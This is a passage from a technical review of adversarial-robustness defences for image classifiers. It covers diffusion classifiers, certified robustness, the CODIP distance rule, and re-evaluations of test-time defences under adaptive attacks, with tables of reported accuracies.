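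Under attack, the trained model on its own does much worse than the ideal one. Chen and colleagues therefore move the input before classifying it. In five steps, they change it by up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ so as to reduce the denoising error without any label, which should make it a more typical image of no particular class. They call this likelihood maximisation, and the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier, or RDC. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images:

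| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| likelihood maximisation, then a WideResNet-70-16 | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| RDC (both) | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| adversarial training, ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

Most of RDC's robustness in ℓ∞ comes from the preparatory move, since a separate classifier gets 71.68% after the same move. Comparing denoising errors instead of using that classifier adds four points in ℓ∞ and seven in ℓ2. With 512 images, each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about two points, so RDC's 4.77-point lead over adversarial training is less certain than it looks.

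Its advantage is clearer on StAdv, an attack that none of the models were trained against, which bends a picture slightly instead of changing its brightness. Under this attack, both adversarially trained networks have less than 6% accuracy, while RDC has 89.45%. The diffusion classifier alone scores 93.55%, the same as its clean accuracy. Perhaps slight bending doesn't affect the denoising comparison, but the unchanged accuracy may also mean that the attack failed to work on this kind of classifier.

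#### How well the attacks tested it

Diffusion-based defences are difficult to attack properly because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps and depends on random noise. One such defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and then runs an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues cut its accuracy from a reported 71.29% to 44.53%. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have since found that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents an attack that computes full gradients with less memory. Against diffusion purification on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 42.75%, compared with 61.57% under an earlier attack.

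These drops concern purification, but Chen and colleagues note that likelihood maximisation is a form of purification. Their main attack on RDC treated this maximisation as if it had no effect on the gradient. Because of limited memory, they could compute the exact gradient only for a version with one step instead of five. On that version, accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one, which is somewhat reassuring. RDC's gradients were also far less random than DiffPure's. An attack with exact gradients through all five steps would be a better test, and the 2026 methods may now make one feasible.

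#### Certificates and cost

A certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the label, so it doesn't depend on how good current attacks are. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change with the input. The resulting certificates are small, since they can never exceed 0.39 in ℓ2 and averaged 0.156.

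Larger certificates come from randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies. If noise of standard deviation 0.25 leaves a class with 99% of the votes and every other class with at most 1%, the winner is safe against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.58. A standard diffusion classifier expects a clean input, so Chen and colleagues built one for noisy inputs. It denoises the noisy copy without a label, adds more noise, denoises again under each label, and picks the label whose results agree best with the first one. The shares of images with a correct and certified label were:

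| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 32.8% |

These certificates apply to the smoothed vote, not to RDC. They also don't cover the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, which can move an image by 1.74 in ℓ2.

Certificates also require an enormous amount of computation. Chen and colleagues estimate 100 million to a billion network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image. Their stated settings of 10,000 noisy copies, 100 or 1,000 noise levels and ten classes multiply to a tenth of that, but even the lower figure is far more than CODIP's 300 gradient computations. Labelling an image without a certificate takes one evaluation per class at each noise level. For RDC, the researchers modified the model to predict the noise for all classes at once, which removes the need for a separate evaluation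 for each class but requires extra training.

A method that needs less computation is to add the same noise to the image for every class. Some noise samples are harder to predict than others, but when all classes share the same samples, this difficulty largely cancels in the comparison. With shared noise, eight noise levels were enough to preserve accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, in the earlier experiments with RDC's classifier, using fewer levels substantially lowered accuracy under attack while barely affecting clean accuracy, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how many levels a defender can skip.

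Recent work has mostly looked for ways to get the same benefits with less computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports a different kind of generative classifier that comes within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class version of ImageNet, with 1/89 of the computation. But it did not match the diffusion classifier on sketches. The researchers infer that the diffusion classifier's robustness on sketches comes from training on denoising and not from modelling the images of each class. If so, the resemblance to nearest-neighbour labelling may explain less of a diffusion classifier's behaviour than the theory suggests.

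*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models only while training an ordinary classifier, so they add no computation at test time. It notes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training. To certify robustness, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) models each class as a cloud of points in a pretrained network's features. The method runs 9 to 12 times faster than pipelines that denoise an image and then classify it, but those pipelines still certify more images on ImageNet. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) observes that research on diffusion classifiers has concentrated on accuracy and given little attention to systematic failures.

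### How a denoising error differs from an attack distance

An attack distance measures how far an attack moves the input, while a denoising error measures how badly the unmoved input fits a class. A classifier that uses this error doesn't look for changes that would improve the fit, so the error doesn't show how far the input would have to move to fit better.

Suppose each image is a single number, and the error for a class is the squared distance to its only image. If A's image is at 0 and B's is at 10, an input at 4.6 has errors of 21.16 for A and 29.16 for B. The gap is 8, and the input is 0.4 from the boundary at 5. If B's image is at 4 instead, an input at 1 has errors of 1 and 9. The gap is again 8, but the boundary is now at 2, which is 1.0 away. A defender therefore can't treat a large gap in errors as a large safety margin without knowing how quickly the gap closes as the input changes,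 so the certificates need a limit on that rate.

The two measurements also fail in different ways. CODIP can favour a class that its search never reaches. Denoising error avoids this because a class that fits badly gets a large error. It also doesn't start the class that the network already predicts at a distance of zero. But a poor model can produce a misleading error however many noise samples the defender averages. Chen and colleagues found much larger errors on attacked images in their trained model than in the ideal one, and suggest that inaccurate estimates of the images' likelihood are one possible cause.

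### Distances inside a network

Pixel distance is a poor way to compare photographs, so another option is to measure distance in a network's internal layers, where images of the same class should be closer together. CODIP took a step in this direction by trying LPIPS, with mixed results. However, the attack also changes the image's representation in those layers.

Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, followed attacked images through three normally trained networks, two for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. At each hidden layer, they searched the training images of the true class and the wrongly predicted class for those nearest to the attacked image, and recorded what share belonged to the true class.

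In the first layers, most neighbours usually came from the true class. After PGD attacks in ℓ∞, the neighbours switched to the wrong class in deeper layers, and by the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network nearly all of them belonged to it. After minimal-change attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ2, the true class often still had the majority near the last hidden layer, even though the network's final label was wrong. Measuring distances to blends of nearby training images, instead of counting neighbours, gave similar results.

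The size of the attacks probably explains part of this contrast. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attacks moved images by an average ℓ2 distance of 1.46, seven times the minimal ℓ2 attack's 0.21. In the noise experiments of Wu and colleagues, minimal-change attacks were also the easiest to undo.

A defender who labels images by their neighbours in a hidden layer therefore has to choose which layer to use. The attack changes activations least in the early layers, but the classes still overlap there, so the nearest neighbours often don't indicate the right class reliably even for clean images. Later layers separate the classes better, but the attack also moves images further toward the wrong class there. Pócoš and colleagues compared only two classes at a time, using pairs that the attacks often confused, so their counts don't show how accurate this labelling would be with all ten classes. They suggest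 repeating the measurements on adversarially trained networks, where the drift toward the wrong class might be slower.

They also found that clean images were on average closer to the class that the attack later reached than to the other wrong classes. Untargeted attacks therefore tend to end in a class that was already nearby, so the hard comparison between "cat" and "dog" is the usual one, whether distance is measured inside the network or in pixels.

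## Attacks aimed at the distance rule itself

In CODIP's main experiments, the adversary attacks the base classifier and ignores the distance rule. But the assumption behind the rule has to hold for every image the adversary could make within the budget, including images designed to put the distances in the wrong order.

### A different goal for the adversary

An attack on the base classifier succeeds when a wrong class gets the highest logit, while an attack on the distance rule succeeds when a wrong class gets the shortest attack distance. An image can meet either condition without meeting the other.

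For example, a classifier might take two input values and return one of three classes. It returns "frog" when the second value exceeds 1.5, "dog" when the first exceeds 1 and the second doesn't exceed 1.5, and "cat" otherwise. It is confident in "cat" when both values are at most 0.5. Its confidence in "dog" rises slowly, so the confident set for "dog" includes only inputs whose first value is at least 5 and second is at most 1. Its confidence in "frog" rises fast, and the confident set for "frog" starts where the second value is 1.6. The clean input is (0, 0), a cat, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 1.2.

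| Input | Classifier returns | Distance to "cat" | Distance to "dog" | Distance to "frog" | The rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | cat | 0 | 5.0 | 1.6 | cat |
| (1.2, 0) | dog | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 | cat |
| (0, 1.2) | cat | 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.4 | frog |

The adversary can fool the classifier within the budget only by entering the "dog" region, because "frog" begins 1.5 away. Everywhere the adversary can reach in the "dog" region, "cat" keeps the shortest distance, so a test that used only attacks on the classifier would find the rule right every time. But any move of more than 1.05 straight toward "frog" defeats the rule, even though the classifier itself is still right up to 1.5. The smallest attack that defeats the rule is therefore 1.05, only slightly more than the 1 needed to fool the classifier. The 2ε condition does not rule out this failure, since it guarantees the rule only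 against attacks smaller than 0.8.

### Images that the attack never changed

The usual test also misses such points for a practical reason. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out that AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it finds no change that fools the network, or when the network was already wrong. If a defender runs AutoAttack on the base classifier and passes the output to a test-time defence, many of the "attacked" images are clean, and on a robust network most of them are.

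If Blau and colleagues kept this default, the attack would have altered only 25.21% of the CIFAR-10 images, since their WideResNet-70-16 labels 91.09% correctly when clean and 65.88% under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. CODIP is deterministic, so it gives an unaltered image the same label as before. Its accuracy falls from 88.18% on clean images to 72.02% under attack, and that entire 16.16-point drop must come from the altered images. For at least 64% of them, the shortest measured distance would then have been to a wrong class. The same arithmetic gives at least 58% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and 47% for the CIFAR-100 WideResNet-70-16 under that attack.

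The results on the normally trained network suggest that they did keep the default. CODIP's accuracy there was between 1.10% and 1.24% under all four attacks, although the largest can move an image about seven times as far in ℓ2 as the smallest. If that accuracy came from recovered images, it should have fallen as the attacks got larger, because recovery should get harder. The similar results would make sense if the attacks altered only the 95.26% of images that the network had labelled correctly, and CODIP recovered almost none of them. The 1.1% would then come from the same few clean images each time, which the network gets wrong and CODIP gets right.

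AutoAttack also doesn't try to make a wrong label more confident once it has one, so its images may be easier than necessary for a defence to repair. For three defences, Croce and colleagues compared AutoAttack's default output with images that an attack had pushed to the highest loss it could find, whether or not the base network was fooled. All results are for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, in percent:

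| Defence | Base network alone | Default AutoAttack images | Highest-loss images | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| contrastive purification | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |

SODEF sends the network's features through a layer that solves a differential equation, and contrastive purification adjusts the image until altered copies of it produce similar features. With the default images, each defence appears to gain between 6 and 8 points. The last column includes any attacks on the defence itself, and there each defence does slightly worse than the network it was meant to protect.

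When the attack matches the training budget, CODIP gains 6 to 10 points on CIFAR-10. Their similarity to the gains that vanished doesn't prove that these would vanish too, but a gain of that size on AutoAttack images is weak evidence. CODIP's larger gains are harder to dismiss by analogy. For example, when the ImageNet network trained for ℓ2 faces an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, the base classifier labels only 6.19% of images correctly. The attack must therefore have altered all but a few of the images that the classifier first labelled correctly, and CODIP still reaches 25.23%.

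Clean copies are easier for Hedge Defense than failed attacks. Croce and colleagues suggest this is because a failed attack tends to leave the image close to the boundary, where the defence is more likely to turn a correct label into a wrong one. This is the same problem as with the frog in the toy classifier, but on a real network.

### Nine defences under closer attack

Croce and colleagues tested nine test-time defences, including the three above. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and chose the attack to suit it. Running times are relative to the base network, and accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

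| Defence | Cost | Originally reported | Re-evaluated | Base network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| closed-loop control | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD | 4× | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
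| contrastive purification | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| score-based purification | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

(Closed-loop control faced a budget of only 2/255, and its first figure comes from a reproduction of the original test.) Five of the defences are built on networks that were already robust. None improves on its network, and four lower its accuracy by 1 to 5.5 points. The other four add some robustness, but the best reaches only 33.7% accuracy, far below an ordinary adversarially trained network.

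Hedge Defense is the most relevant case here because, like CODIP, it uses the base network's own gradients and needs no extra training. In its original evaluation, it still showed a gain under an adaptive attack, but that attack did not account for the defence's random starting point. Under an attack that did, adding the defence lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 61.0% on one network, left it at 59.2% on another, and raised it from 45.0% to 45.2% on the third.

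Like the literal distance rule, the anti-adversary defence can't correct the network's errors. It shifts each image to raise the network's confidence in the label it already gives, which leaves that label unchanged apart from rare numerical slips. The original tests nevertheless put its robust accuracy at 79.2%, because the shift makes the network confident almost everywhere and the loss becomes too flat to guide attacks that follow it. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the network's labels, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defence. A defence can therefore score highly under attack without changing the network's decision regions.

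Their recommendations follow from such cases. Evaluators should:

- transfer attacks from the base network and from other networks, keeping the altered image even when the attack failed;
- run black-box attacks on the defended system, both ones that use its scores and ones that use only its labels;
- attack the full defence with gradients where possible, and approximate them where they vanish;
- average over any randomness, or fix it;
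- design an attack for the particular defence, and be suspicious if it turns out weaker than a standard one.

CODIP appeared after this study, so it isn't among the nine. Its main tables only partly meet the first recommendation, and the rest of its evidence addresses the other recommendations only slightly.

### Could someone attack CODIP directly?

Blau and colleagues say they attack the classifier "as it is computationally impossible to attack these methods". The running times in the table make this hard to accept for CIFAR-10, where they measured CODIP taking 126 to 240 times as long as the base classifier. Croce and colleagues attacked defences that took 176, 407 and 518 times as long, mostly on samples of 1,000 images. Blau and colleagues also cite three earlier works as precedent. One is the score-based purification in the table's last row, whose accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7%.

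An evaluator can also start with a version of CODIP that searches toward only the two most likely classes. It keeps most of the full method's gain on CIFAR-10 and needs 60 gradient computations per image, compared with 20 for Hedge Defense. The objection is stronger on ImageNet, where even the filtered method searches toward 20 classes and a direct attack would take far more computation.

A better reason for caution is that a direct attack might fail even when an image that fools the defense exists. Gradients through CODIP's 30 rescaled and clipped steps can vanish or explode, as they did for DRQ, which leaves the attacker with no useful gradient to follow. The recommendations therefore include attacks that need only labels.

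The CODIP paper refers readers to an appendix for a white-box test, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters, but gives none of the results in the main text. Calling the test white-box also doesn't establish what the attacker targeted, since most of AutoAttack is white-box and Blau and colleagues aimed it at the base classifier. To test the assumption behind the distance rule, an attack would have to try to change the order of the distances. Blau and colleagues report no such attack in the earlier TETRA paper.

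### Black-box attacks and the class filter

For their black-box test, Blau and colleagues used three attacks that build altered images on a group of substitute networks and then try them on the target. The budget was 16/255 in ℓ∞. They tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, in percent:

| Images | ℓ2 training: base | ℓ2 training: CODIP | ℓ∞ training: base | ℓ∞ training: CODIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
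| clean | 89.40 | 87.80 | 91.10 | 91.00 |
| MI-FGSM | 79.70 | 80.60 | 83.40 | 84.70 |
| Admix | 74.20 | 76.40 | 78.30 | 80.00 |
| L2T | 73.10 | 74.30 | 76.30 | 78.30 |

CODIP raises accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points. L2T, which the paper describes as the strongest current attack of this type, lowers the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy by 16.3 points, of which CODIP recovers 1.2. On the other network, L2T lowers accuracy by 14.8 points and CODIP recovers 2.0.

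These attacks are weak against the base networks. In the main results, what appears to be the same ℓ∞-trained ImageNet network kept only 12.84% accuracy under AutoAttack at half this budget. The images here are also easier, since that network labelled 68.41% of the full validation set correctly before any attack, compared with 91.10% here. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.1%, which would fit a sample of 1,000 images. If the sample is that size, the gain of 1.2 points is a net 12 more images classified correctly.

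None of the three attacks queries the defended system. An adversary with black-box access to a real service could submit an image, see the label that CODIP returns, and adjust the image. The adversary could search for the rule's mistakes this way without knowing anything about distances.

Blau and colleagues did build an attack, RPGD, against one part of the method, the filter that keeps only the most likely classes. RPGD tries to push the true class further down the ranking, not just out of first place. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a list of 20 classes, the true class stayed on the list 2.5 percentage points less often under RPGD than under PGD. The difference reached 5 points for longer lists, but for very short ones PGD removed the true class more often.

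They compare the 2.5 points with CODIP's ImageNet gains of 9 to 26 points and conclude that the method keeps most of its benefit. But the numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 2.5 points measure whether the true class is still on the list, while the gains come from AutoAttack images, which weren't designed to target the list. If an image's true class drops from second place to fifteenth, the image still passes the filter, but its distance to that class may have grown a great deal. Measuring the combined effect would require running the distance comparison on the RPGD images.

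### Attack effort as a warning sign

Defenders can also use how hard images are to attack to flag them instead of labelling them. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack, described earlier, flags an image if a small change gives it another label.

Exact distances make it possible to work out when an adversary can escape detection. Let m be the distance from the clean image to the nearest other label, ε the attack budget, and θ the distance below which the detector raises an alarm. Every image within m of the clean image has the correct label, so an attacked image is at most ε − m from the region with that label. If θ is larger than ε − m, the detector catches every attack on this image. Counter-Attack sets θ equal to ε, which is larger than ε − m for every clean image that the classifier labels correctly.

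Such a detector also raises false alarms. The boundary distances measured by Paiton and colleagues imply that a detector set for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would flag 28 of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images on the adversarially trained network and all 100 on the normally trained one. If the defender lowers θ to avoid this, an adversary with a large enough budget can move the image further into the wrong region, until it is as far from the boundary as a clean image.

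The same move works against the distance rule, since it increases the distance back to "cat" and typically reduces the distance to a confident "dog". The detector at least has a safe setting, though that setting produces many false alarms. The rule has no equivalent, because it has to assign a class to every image.

Both kinds of defence also depend on how well the defender's own attack performs. An adversary can look for an image from which that attack does badly, so that it misses a nearby label or overestimates the distance to "cat". With CODIP, the search can also stall early and record a short distance to a class it never reached. An adversary could therefore defeat CODIP on an image whose true distances are in the right order, so a successful attack wouldn't by itself refute the geometric assumption. Evaluators would first have to check the distances with a better attack.

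Adaptive tests by a defence's own inventors are useful but often miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences that had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences and whose inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing. A distance-based defence would need to be tested with an attack designed around the distances, preferably by someone who wants to break the defence.

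### Whether a higher cost protects the defender

A defender may reply that an attack which takes hundreds of times as much computation is still a worse attack. Croce and colleagues allow for this, writing that slow inference could become a strength if it "can impose even more computation on the attacker" than on the defender.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, each needing about as much compute as one classification, and the defence multiplies the compute for every classification by 126. The attack then needs as much compute as 12,600 undefended classifications instead of 100. But the defender does the extra computation on every image, attacked or not. If one image in a thousand is attacked, the defender uses the compute of 126,000 undefended classifications for every 12,600 the adversary uses. This 10-to-1 ratio is the same as it was without the defence.

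The adversary can often avoid the extra computation too. Croce and colleagues attacked Hedge Defense using a version with 5 steps instead of 20, and the resulting images also fooled the full version. Against SODEF, images made on the undefended network were enough. In DRQ's own tests, attacks that sought stable mistakes on the base network did nearly as well as one that went through the whole method.

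Slow classification is a real obstacle for an adversary who can only submit images and read labels. Croce and colleagues gave RayS 10,000 queries per image, which would take almost three hours at one second per classification if the queries ran one after another. But the delay uses the defender's computing time, and a limit on the number of queries would slow the adversary just as well with a fast classifier.

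Running time is also unreliable protection. Blau and colleagues measured the method at 23 to 127 times the base classifier's time on CIFAR-10 in the TETRA paper, and at 126 to 240 times in the CODIP paper, which used a different graphics card. For one WideResNet-28-10 design, the factor rose from 26 to 126. Whatever caused the difference, an adversary with better code or hardware can benefit from it too.

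A defence does not score higher on benchmarks because attacking it takes more computation. Under the rules that Croce and colleagues describe, the RobustBench ranking excludes models that optimise during inference, randomised models and models whose gradients are zero, because its standard attacks may overestimate their robustness. CODIP optimises during inference, so it is excluded. Croce and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except its random numbers. They use black-box attacks to check for misleading gradients, and don't count an attacker's ignorance of the network as protection.

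They also ask researchers to weigh any gain against the computation it takes, which can be done roughly from CODIP's tables. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, CODIP raises the accuracy of the smaller ℓ∞-trained network, a WideResNet-28-10, from 60.77% to 66.86%. The larger WideResNet-70-16 reaches 65.88% with no test-time defence, and its clean accuracy is 91.09%, against 85.00% for the smaller network with CODIP. The computation in such a network grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so the larger network takes about six times as much as the smaller one, while adding CODIP to the smaller one takes 126 times as much. The two networks also differ in training method, since they come from separate papers. Under ℓ2 attacks of 1.0, a type neither network was trained against, the smaller network with CODIP reaches 53.02%, against 27.21% for the larger one, as long as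 the adversary attacks only the classifier.
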